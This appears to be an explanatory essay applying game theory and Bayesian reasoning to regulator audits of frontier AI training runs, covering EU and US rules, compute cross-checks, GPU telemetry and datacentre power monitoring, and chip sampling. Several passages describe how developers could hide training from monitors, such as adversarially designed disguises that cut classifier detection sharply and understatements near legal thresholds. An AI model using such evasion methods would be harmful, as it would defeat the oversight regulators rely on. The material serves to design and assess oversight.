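# Regulator audits of frontier AI training runs as games of asymmetric information

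## The developer, the regulator and what each knows

An audit of an AI training run is an outside check on whether a company trained a model the way it claims. Typically, a developer finishes training a model and tells its regulator that it followed the rules: it used no more computing power than it declared, ran the required safety tests and recorded whatever went wrong. The regulator can accept this report or pay specialists to read the logs, question the engineers and test the model. Such an audit is expensive and may miss real violations. The developer knows what happened during the run, and it writes the report knowing that the regulator must decide whether to audit.

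Game theory is the mathematics of decisions like these, where one party's best choice depends on what another does. Applied to audits, it can show when an inspection is worthwhile, what a developer will report, and what the regulator should believe afterwards. These results always depend on assumptions, some of them strong. Most of the theory of audits comes from work on arms inspection and tax collection, and very little from work on AI.

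### What a training run is, and what stays private

Current AI models learn from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that data pass through layers of connected nodes, and when the output is wrong an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights. A training run carries out this process on a large cluster of specialised chips. A frontier run is meant to produce a model at or near the best of its time, and developing such a model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The size of a run is usually measured by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds that compute for frontier language models has grown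 about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The training history of a model is the whole set of facts about how the developer made it: compute, data, the stages of training, the tests along the way and any incidents. Even the compute figure is open to argument. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the resources a developer uses upstream of the final system, because a narrow count could leave out work that the model depended on. It singles out the loophole of distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of an older one and could then report only the second step, which takes fewer resources.

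Developers keep most of this history private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, but the indicators changed between editions, so the two averages are not directly comparable. Training data and training compute were among the topics the companies disclosed least about. AI21 Labs published a compute figure in 2024 but not in 2025. When developers disclose too little, outsiders have to infer what they can. Epoch AI, for example, has estimated the compute used to train some models from their benchmark scores.

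A developer that kept every rule has the same commercial reason to say little as one that broke them, so this silence is not a sign of guilt. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains, a full declaration of how a laboratory used its compute would contain its core intellectual property, the weights and algorithms, whereas a list of the data centres it owns would be much less useful to a rival. In other industries, the law overrides such secrecy. Drug companies must admit inspectors to their plants, and tax authorities can demand a firm's books. But a regulator with access must still decide when to inspect and what to look for, and firms may influence what it sees. Banks tend to game their stress tests, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI firms might have similar room to shape what they hand over.

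### The case as a game

In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs. Here the players are the developer and the regulator. A strategy is a complete plan of action, such as "audit every developer that reports compliance". A payoff is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome is for one player. A player who is unsure of the outcome compares expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A player's type is what it privately knows. The developer's type is either compliant or violating, depending on its training history, and the regulator knows only how likely each type is.

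Six numbers describe the example, and they stay fixed from here on.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Prior probability of a violation, before the regulator sees any evidence | 0.2 |
| B | Burden on the developer of complying, or of owning up to a violation | 20 |
| F | Fine when an audit exposes a violation | 50 |
| c | Cost of an audit to the regulator | 10 |
| d | Detection probability: the chance that an audit exposes a violation that took place | 0.8 |
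| H | Harm averted when a violation comes to light | 100 |

The numbers are illustrative, chosen mainly to keep the arithmetic easy. Nobody has measured them for real training runs. F is the developer's total loss if a violation is exposed, and a violator who isn't exposed loses nothing. The regulator gets the benefit H whether an audit reveals the violation or the developer admits it.

On the prior alone, an audit is worth doing, because its expected benefit is p × d × H = 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16 and its cost is 10. A violator who hides the violation expects to lose d × F = 0.8 × 50 = 40 if sure of an audit, which is twice the burden of 20, and nothing if sure that no audit will come.

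The regulator in the example cares about harm and does not count the fine as income. In *The Tax Compliance Game*, by Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), the US tax agency, the IRS, instead maximises revenue, including fines, net of the cost of audits. That objective suits a tax collector, but the more natural precedent for AI is *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, by Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in which the regulator minimises expected damage plus the cost of enforcement. The example also starts from an audit that can miss a violation but never flags a compliant developer. Lambin and Raizonville make the same simplification, but real audits can err in both directions.

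The prior is probably the hardest of the six to pin down in practice. In the 1980s the IRS audited randomly selected returns line by line, so it had some idea of how much understatement a careful audit would find. Even those figures were too low where taxpayers hid cash from the auditor, as Graetz and colleagues point out. A regulator facing a handful of frontier developers has no such random sample, so its prior of 0.2 is a judgement.

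### Hidden history and hidden choice

The table gives B two meanings because the developer can be in either of two positions.

In a case of hidden history, the run is over and the developer has either broken the rules or not, so it can only decide what to report. B is then what the developer would lose by admitting a violation, through delay, repairs and perhaps retraining. Tax is the standard example. By the time a taxpayer fills in the form, the year's income is fixed, and the taxpayer decides only how much of it to declare. An audit can reveal a past violation, and the threat of an audit can push the developer to admit it, but neither can undo it.

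In a case of hidden choice, the developer is still deciding whether to comply, and the regulator cannot observe the decision. B is now the cost of complying. The model comes from arms control, where a state decides whether to divert nuclear material while under periodic inspection. The threat of an audit can prevent the violation altogether. The probability of a violation, which was an input under hidden history (p = 0.2 in the table), is now a result of the analysis because it depends on how likely the developer thinks an audit is. Economists draw the same distinction between hidden information and hidden action, or between adverse selection and moral hazard.

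Real cases combine hidden choices with hidden histories. If a developer skips a required step in March, the regulator cannot see that choice, and by the time the developer reports in September, the choice has become part of a history that the regulator doesn't know. The regulator's prior in September should therefore reflect what developers had an incentive to do in March. Some models also combine the two by letting developers differ in character. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a firm that may be committed to compliance in all circumstances or may be strategic and violate the rules when it benefits from doing so. The inspector cannot tell which kind of firm it faces.

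### Equilibrium and mixed strategies

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. It is a consistency condition rather than a forecast, because a game can have several equilibria and people do not always reach one.

The simplest inspection games have no equilibrium in which both sides act predictably. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) argues that, whatever the outcome, one side wants to switch. If the inspector is certain to come, the other party complies and the inspection is wasted. If the inspector is certain to stay away, the other party commits a violation, and an inspection would have been worthwhile. The equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with definite probabilities.

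A small case shows how that can be stable. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, devised a game in which an inspector must spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods. In the version with one inspection and two periods, a state may attempt one violation and can see whether the inspector has come. It gains 1 if the violation succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and the inspector's payoffs are the reverse. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a general solution, by which the inspector should come in the first period with probability 1/3. If the state violates at once, the inspector catches it one time in three, so its expected gain is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If it waits, then one time in three the inspector has already used up the inspection and the state can violate freely for a gain of 1. Otherwise the inspection is still to come, so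 the state stays legal and gains nothing, which makes its expected gain 1/3 again. Since both plans are equally good, the state may as well randomise too, and if it violates in the first period with probability 1/3, the inspector has no reason to prefer coming early or late.

Economists use a stricter notion, perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE), when players move one after another and learn something in between, as a regulator does from a report. PBE also restricts what each player can believe.

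### Bayes' rule and the weight of evidence

Bayes' rule says how a probability should change when evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.2 is the same as odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. For any piece of evidence E,

$$\frac{P(\text{violating}\mid E)}{P(\text{compliant}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{violating})}{P(\text{compliant})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{violating})}{P(E\mid \text{compliant})}$$

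The posterior odds of a violation are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the developer violated the rules divided by its probability if the developer complied. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of a violation, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose the regulator audits at random and finds nothing. A violating developer gets that result with probability 1 − d = 0.2 and a compliant one always does, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2. The odds of a violation fall from 1:4 to 1:20, and the probability from 0.2 to about 0.05. Suppose instead that, before any audit, the regulator notices an odd pattern of power use that occurs in half of violating runs and a tenth of compliant ones (these rates are also invented). The likelihood ratio is 5, so the odds rise to 5:4 and the probability to about 0.56, well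 below the 0.9 that someone might guess from the 10 per cent false-alarm rate alone.

Reports are harder to interpret than power readings because the developer chooses what to write. Suppose compliant developers always report compliance. If every violator does the same, a report of compliance has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the regulator's probability of a violation stays at 0.2. If half of the violators admit the violation, the ratio for a report of compliance is 0.5, and the probability falls to 1/9, or about 0.11. The evidential value of the report thus depends on the developer's strategy, which itself depends on what the regulator will do after reading the report, so beliefs and strategies have to be solved for together. If the regulator receives a report that neither type of developer would ever send, the likelihood ratio is zero over zero and Bayes' rule does not determine what the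 regulator should believe.

### From arms control to AI

Dresher's inspection game dates from the early 1960s and addressed how to police an arms treaty with a limited number of visits. In 1966 Michael Maschler extended the approach to players whose interests are not exactly opposed, and showed that an inspector does better if it can commit to its plan beforehand. John Harsanyi introduced the idea of a type in papers of 1967 and 1968, which made it possible to analyse games where one side does not know what the other knows.

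Economists came to enforcement through the study of crime. In 1968 Gary Becker treated crime as a rational decision that weighs gain against the chance and size of punishment, and Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo later applied this to tax evasion. Graetz and colleagues objected that their work took the chance of an audit as given. By official estimates the American "income tax gap" had grown from $29 billion in 1973 to $87 billion in 1981, Congress was adding penalties almost yearly, and the prevailing models had no tax agency that could react. Graetz and colleagues made the IRS a player in a game where the taxpayer reports first and the agency decides whether to audit after seeing the report. They also dropped the assumption, present in earlier work by two of them, that the agency could commit to an audit policy in advance, because it would want to depart from the policy once the returns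 were in. They did assume that audits always discover the true income, an assumption that fits training runs poorly.

Work on AI has so far taken up parts of this tradition. Lambin and Raizonville study a firm whose algorithm may harm the public, for instance through its pricing, and a regulator that conducts fallible audits and cannot see how hard the firm tried to prevent harm. If the regulator can observe how explainable the algorithm is, explainability can signal compliance. But if explainable algorithms also make firms easier to convict, the regulator may audit them more, and firms may prefer to stay opaque. The model is one of hidden choice, and the firm files no report that could be false. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of machine unlearning, the removal of particular data from a trained model, as a game, but assumes the auditor has complete information about the model's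 characteristics. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) adapts the classical inspection game to AI oversight, with a "solver" and an auditor as the players. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the payoffs of a developer that follows the rules, secretly breaks them or stays outside the regime. It takes the probability of a sanction as given, as Becker does.

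As of December 2026, there appears to be no published perfect Bayesian equilibrium model of the problem that opened this section, though one may exist. In that problem, a developer with a private training history files a report it could falsify, and the regulator reads the report and decides whether to pay for an audit that may be wrong. Lukyanov's model has private information on both sides, imperfect detection and a repeated relationship, but it covers regulation in general and the firm sends no report. The 1986 tax game is still the closest match for the order of moves.

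## The evidence a regulator can obtain about a training run

A regulator can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a piece of evidence should change its beliefs, as long as it knows how often that kind of evidence is misleading. The law requires developers to supply some of the evidence about a training run, and the rest comes from cloud companies, chips, power meters and employees. Most of this evidence concerns compute. Data, safety tests and incidents leave far fewer traces that an outsider can check.

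### What the law makes visible

The European Union has the most developed rules. Its AI Act covers general-purpose AI models and puts extra duties on those that may pose systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how the Act uses training compute to identify these models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total is legally presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Grok 4 used about fifty times the threshold amount of compute. Under aggressive projections, hundreds of models will exceed the threshold by 2026, and Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP so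 that the regulator could concentrate on fewer models.

The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which carries the text as amended to July 2026, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition or after it learns that the model will. The notification must include the information showing that the model meets the condition or will meet it. A developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may designate a model that the developer has not reported. Erben and colleagues think a developer would normally know that its model will meet the condition one to three weeks before the main stage of training begins, because committing that much hardware requires a plan. An early notification therefore describes a plan, and they suggest that the developer file a fuller account once training is over.

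Even developers of general-purpose models below the threshold must keep technical documentation of the compute they used, the training time, the model's design and its known or estimated energy consumption, and they must hand it over on request. Refusing is itself an offence, for which the Commission can fine them, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.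 The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with developers as the AI Office's first tool, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The fine F in the running example therefore represents the loss a violator expects in practice, which could be well below the legal maximum, or above it if the model has to leave the European market.

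More detailed rules came into force on 10 August. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access for an evaluation to include source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission may also tell the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. An audit can come long after the run, because the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended. An investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

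In the United States, the main duties come from California and New York. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. They must also assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally and send the state quarterly summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds this requirement too vague about what the summaries should contain. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's. It requires developers to report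 incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As amended, it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both state laws penalise false statements as well as missing ones, so a developer that files a dishonest report takes a legal risk. But even if an audit were certain, the expected penalty for one violation in California would be $800,000 at the example's detection probability of 0.8, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model. Damage to the developer's reputation may matter more than the fine.

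### Checking a declared compute figure

The compute figure is the easiest part of a report to check, since there are two independent ways to calculate it. One starts from the hardware:

$$\text{compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{training time} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical speed that the chips achieve, usually between 20 and 60 per cent for language models. The other calculation starts from the model:

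$$\text{compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mainly its weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to run a token forward through the model and about four to work backward and find out how each parameter should change. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.

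Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows how the two estimates of training compute should agree. For this 405-billion-parameter model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed count. Meta trained it on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would need about 67 days to do 3.8 × 10^25 operations, an ordinary length for a run of that size. If a developer declared the same cluster and duration but a model and dataset that implied a tenth of the compute, something would be wrong.

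Erben and colleagues propose that regulators require both figures and compare them. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of up to 2, and they would treat a factor of more than 10 as evidence of non-compliance. Neither cut-off comes with an error rate, so a regulator cannot calculate a likelihood ratio. Suppose a developer trained a model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and understated one of the two figures to put it just under the European threshold. The figures would differ by a factor of a little less than 4, which is more than honest estimates should produce but too little to count as evidence of non-compliance. If the run had used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the same understatement would leave a gap that honest estimates could also produce. The comparison is therefore weakest close to the threshold, where a small understatement makes the most legal difference.

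Cross-checking tests only whether the developer's statements agree with one another. The regulator can add a third estimate from energy consumption, but the developer usually supplies that figure too. Erben and colleagues accept that cross-checking cannot rule out fraud, and that direct verification would require the regulator, or someone it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

Cloud providers can give a regulator figures that do not come from the developer. Companies that rent out large clusters, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, keep billing records of which customer had which chips and for how long. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, rented for weeks, suggest a large training run. Multiplying the number of chips by the time and an assumed utilisation gives an upper bound on the run's size. The bound can be loose, because the customer may have used part of the cluster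 for other work. The records are also less independent when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. The law is a bigger obstacle than the technology. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission any right to cloud records. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud providers to confirm their figures.

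Evidence is harder to obtain when a developer arranges its computing work to hide it from a regulator. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) concludes that cloud providers could probably detect such arrangements. The argument rests on assumptions about what providers can observe, and a field trial would strengthen it.

To find undeclared runs, a regulator could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must under money-laundering rules. A 2023 US executive order imposed a limited version of this requirement for foreign customers, but the government rescinded the order in January 2025. A regulator could also map large clusters using company announcements, chip sales and satellite images. Such a map would narrow down who could have trained a large model, but it would not show whether any of them did.

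A regulator can also estimate training compute from the finished model's performance, because language models get better at predicting text in a fairly regular way as training compute grows. This requires no confidential information from the developer, and it works on models that were never declared. Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. But good engineering can produce such models too, since developers keep finding ways to get more performance from the same compute. Compute also predicts average performance across many tasks much better than performance on any one of them. Without published error rates for this test, a regulator cannot say how much more likely a surprisingly strong model is to come from an under-reported run than from good engineering. The test seems a reasonable way to choose which developers to question,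 but poor grounds for a penalty.

### Readings from chips and power meters

Physical measurements are the only kind of indirect evidence with published detection and false-alarm rates. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, continuously measure their own power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) asked whether nine such readings, taken once a second, are enough to recognise training. The readings reveal nothing about the data or the weights, which removes one of the developer's main objections to monitoring.

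Researchers ran about 1,400 jobs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training runs, almost half of them disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, in which a trained model answers requests, and the rest were tasks such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier made of 400 decision trees was tested on half-minute stretches from runs it had not seen before. It correctly identified 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else. Training can be distinguished from inference because the backward half of each training step brings the computation per token to about three times that of inference, which uses more energy.

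Developers can adapt to monitoring that they know about, though they usually lose some computing power or efficiency by doing so. Rahman and Tajdari tested how well the classifier handles such adaptation by withholding one type of disguise at a time from it and then testing it on that type. Average accuracy was 95.2 per cent on most unfamiliar disguises, but fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on those designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The detection rate was higher, at least 99.6 per cent, for disguised training across several GPUs. This is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, but the largest machines in the experiment had eight GPUs and a frontier cluster has tens of thousands.

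All these rates assume that the readings are genuine. If the developer owns the chips, the regulator needs hardware that protects the counters, signs the data and runs only approved monitoring software. A power meter on the building's supply avoids this problem because the regulator can own it. In most large runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the power draw rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a test for this rhythm. Its pace drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the test uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can track a signal of changing frequency through noise.

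In simulations with 200 five-minute recordings of each kind, the method caught at least 96 per cent of the training runs, with the threshold set for a 1 per cent false alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Over a full day, the method still caught 87 per cent of 200 runs hidden with the most effective concealment that Kimpson and colleagues found, and it raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 recordings without a hidden run.

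No one has yet confirmed these numbers in a real data centre. Measurements at that scale are proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues used a published model of training power and built their own model of inference, which they could not check against measured traces. The false-alarm rate is the less certain of the two because it depends on how closely ordinary work in a real data centre resembles the simulated work. Some ordinary work may look like training, because large batches of inference and the chips' power controllers can both run in regular cycles.

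### What a flag is worth

If a developer has declared that a data centre will only run inference, any training there is a violation. Based on the telemetry results, a flag from the classifier has a likelihood ratio of 0.989 / 0.0306, or about 32. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.011 / 0.9694, or about 0.011. The table applies both ratios to three priors. Its last two columns use the lowest detection rate for disguised training, 43 per cent, and assume that the false-alarm rate stays the same.

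| Prior probability of a violation | After a flag | After silence | After a flag, disguised training | After silence, disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 0.01% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 78% | 0.1% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 89% | 0.3% | 78% | 13% |

The same flag can therefore mean that a violation is likely or still unlikely. With a prior of 1 per cent, three flags in four are false, even though the classifier is right about 98 per cent of the time. A regulator that monitors every data centre in a country is probably closer to the first row than to the last.

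A developer that is good at hiding violations weakens the evidence from a classifier's silence more than the evidence from a flag. At the example's prior of 0.2, skilled hiding lowers the probability of a violation after a flag only from 89 to 78 per cent, but raises it after silence from 0.3 to 13 per cent. In the running example, an audit costs 10 and is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 if there is a violation, so it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 12.5 per cent. After silence, the regulator can therefore skip the audit if the developer is bad at hiding violations, but an audit is still just worth its cost if the developer is good at it. These figures treat the developer's behaviour as fixed, whereas in equilibrium a developer that expects flags may also change what it does and what it reports.

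The ratio of 32 applies to a single half-minute window, and a day has 2,880 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, a chip that did nothing but inference would produce about 88 false flags a day. A regulator would have to combine the windows, but it can multiply their ratios only if the flags are independent. Two independent flags would have a joint ratio of about 1,000. But if the classifier wrongly flags an unusual inference job once, it will probably do so again a minute later, so the second flag may add very little evidence. Kimpson and colleagues handle this more carefully by setting a false-alarm rate for the run as a whole, and a regulator should ask for that figure for any monitoring system.

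The likelihood ratio also depends on what the developer was allowed to do. If it had permission to train in that building, the sensors would raise a flag whether or not it followed the rules, so the ratio would be close to 1. The sensors are most useful for detecting training where none is allowed, and much less useful when a developer discloses a run but lies about its size.

### Sampling chips: a calculation from 2023

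A regulator could also inspect the chips themselves. In an early proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) estimated how many chips would need inspecting. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory. An inspector would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the developer for training records that account for them. One chip with a fingerprint from a forbidden run would be enough to expose the run.

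The number of inspections follows from basic probability. Let the developer own N chips, each of which can do a operations a day, and let the forbidden run take W operations over T days. The run then occupies at least W/(aT) chips, so a chip chosen at random took part with probability W/(aTN). If chips save fingerprints at random moments, f times a day on average, the chance that a chip saved at least one in a monitoring period of M days is 1 − e^(−fM). One inspection therefore succeeds with probability

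$$q=\frac{W}{aTN}\left(1-e^{-fM}\right)$$

The chance that k inspections all fail is (1 − q)^k. For a detection probability of d, this must be no greater than 1 − d, which means that k must be at least log(1 − d)/log(1 − q). The inspector can spread these visits over the T/M monitoring periods that the run lasts, so the number needed in each period is

$$s\ \ge\ \frac{\log(1-d)}{\log(1-q)}\cdot\frac{M}{T}$$

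One row of Shavit's table covers a hypothetical model of 280 billion parameters that takes 9.9 × 10^24 operations to train, almost exactly the threshold the EU later chose. An H100 running at full speed does 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day, so training takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. Suppose the developer owns 100,000 chips, each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, and the monitoring period is 30 days. A random chip took part with probability 0.00314 and has a fingerprint with probability 0.95, so q, their product, is about 0.003. To detect the run with probability 0.9, the inspector needs to inspect about 63 chips every 30 days, or 771 a year, which is less than 1 per cent of the chips.

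By the same formula, the running example's detection probability of 0.8 would take 539 inspections a year, and 0.99 would take 1,542. The size of the forbidden work affects the number of inspections much more. If the work were as large as Grok 4's whole training run and the other numbers stayed the same, 15 inspections a year would give a detection probability of 0.9, because the work would occupy about one chip in six.

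W counts only the work done after the run passes the legal limit, because a fingerprint saved earlier looks like evidence of a smaller, permitted run. For this reason, Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. The formula also holds only if the regulator knows about every chip, nobody has tampered with the fingerprints and inspectors make no mistakes.

These conditions make the calculation more historical than practical. The H100 is no longer the newest chip, and many of the chips already sold in 2023 lacked the necessary security features. When Erben and colleagues reviewed the idea in 2025, the technology it requires was still unavailable. The staffing estimate remains interesting, though. Shavit estimated that finding a run of about 10^25 operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector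 checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 people, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in the field in 2021.

### Tests, data and incidents

A developer can break the rules without using more compute than it declared, for example by skipping a required safety test or leaving an incident out of its report. A power meter would record the same readings whether or not the developer did either of these things, so the readings have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't help the regulator tell whether it did.

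Access to the model helps a regulator to some extent. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Evaluators with black-box access can only put questions to the model and read its answers. With grey-box access they can see some of its internal workings, and with white-box access they can see all of them and retrain the model. Deeper access, more time and better information about how the developer built the model should all make evaluators less likely to miss dangers or exaggerate them. Evaluators often get little of any of these. For example, two outside groups, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

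Even unlimited access to a model would not tell a regulator everything about its history. If evaluators find a dangerous ability that the developer's report said was absent, the regulator has good reason to doubt the report, but it does not know whether the developer skipped the test, ran it badly or hid the result. To find out, it needs logs, emails and accounts from people who were there. If a log no longer exists, the regulator also has to decide how to interpret its absence.

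Employees are often the only source for such facts. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act, and California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers. Erben and colleagues recommend secure channels for anonymous reports from staff at both developers and cloud companies. Nobody has measured what share of violations insiders would report or how many reports would be mistaken, so any likelihood ratio is a guess. The absence of a complaint is weak evidence of compliance, especially soon after a run, when everyone who knows about a violation still works for the company. The five-year limitation period for European fines helps a little, because the Commission can still act on a report from an engineer who leaves two years after the run.

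## The inspection game and why both sides randomise

A developer can also think about the regulator's evidence before it breaks a rule. Suppose it is deciding whether to run a required safety test that would delay a release by a month. It will want to know how likely the regulator is to find out if it skips the test. This is a case of hidden choice, and in the simplest version the developer files no report. The regulator decides whether to audit without any hint of what the developer did, and the developer decides without knowing whether an audit will come. (A regulator that can respond to a report is playing a different game.)

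### Payoffs and the mixed equilibrium

The numbers of the running example give the following payoffs, with the developer's first in each cell.

| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | −20, −10 | −20, 0 |
| Developer violates | −40, −30 | 0, −100 |

A developer that complies bears the burden B = 20 whether or not the regulator audits. A violator loses dF = 40 on average if the regulator audits and nothing otherwise. For the regulator, an undiscovered violation does harm of H = 100. An audit discovers a violation four times in five, so it reduces the expected harm to 20, but it costs 10.

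In every cell of this table, one player gains by switching, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomness. If the developer complies and the regulator stays away, the developer could save 20 by violating. If the developer violates, the regulator would rather audit and lose 30 than stay away and lose 100. Once the regulator audits, the developer would rather comply, and once the developer complies, the regulator would rather stay away and save 10.

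Let the regulator audit with probability a. A violator then expects to lose a × d × F, and the developer is indifferent between complying and violating when this equals the burden:

$$B=a\,d\,F\quad\Rightarrow\quad a=\frac{B}{dF}=\frac{20}{0.8\times 50}=0.5$$

If the regulator audited less often than this, the developer would certainly violate, and if it audited more often, the developer would certainly comply. Now let the developer violate with probability v. An audit averts expected harm of v × d × H, and the regulator is indifferent when this equals the cost:

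$$c=v\,d\,H\quad\Rightarrow\quad v=\frac{c}{dH}=\frac{10}{0.8\times 100}=0.125$$

In equilibrium, the regulator therefore audits half of the time and the developer commits a violation one time in eight. When the regulator holds indirect evidence, an audit likewise becomes worth its cost once the probability of a violation reaches 12.5 per cent.

Each player's probability depends on the other player's payoffs. If the burden of compliance rose from 20 to 30, the regulator would audit 75 per cent of the time and violations would stay at 12.5 per cent. If instead the cost of an audit fell from 10 to 5, the regulator would audit as often as before, but violations would halve to 6.25 per cent. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect".

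The equilibrium requires only that neither side can predict the other better than these probabilities allow, so neither has to toss a coin. With many firms, v can also be read as the share that violate. *Inspection and crime prevention* develops this reading for a large population whose members do no equilibrium calculations and copy whoever seems to be doing better. There are too few frontier developers for a share of one in eight to mean much, so here v is best read as the probability the regulator assigns to each one violating.

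### Raising the fine

The fine F appears in the formula for the audit rate but not in the formula for the violation rate. If the fine doubles to 100, the regulator needs to audit only 25 per cent of the time to keep the developer indifferent, and the developer still violates 12.5 per cent of the time. Because there are fewer audits, the probability of an undetected violation, v(1 − ad), rises from 0.125 × 0.6 = 7.5 per cent to 0.125 × 0.8 = 10 per cent.

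| Fine | Audit probability | Violation probability | Undetected violations | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 30 |
| 30 | 83% | 12.5% | 4.2% | 12.5 |
| 50 | 50% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 12.5 |
| 100 | 25% | 12.5% | 10% | 12.5 |
| 200 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 11.3% | 12.5 |

The last column adds the expected harm to the expected spending on audits. The total is the same for all fines of 30 or more, because each unit saved on audits is offset by an extra unit of undetected harm. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew the same conclusion about crime in 1989, arguing that a harsher penalty changes how often the police enforce the law but not the crime rate. This result, known as the penalty paradox, depends on several premises, some of which look doubtful for AI.

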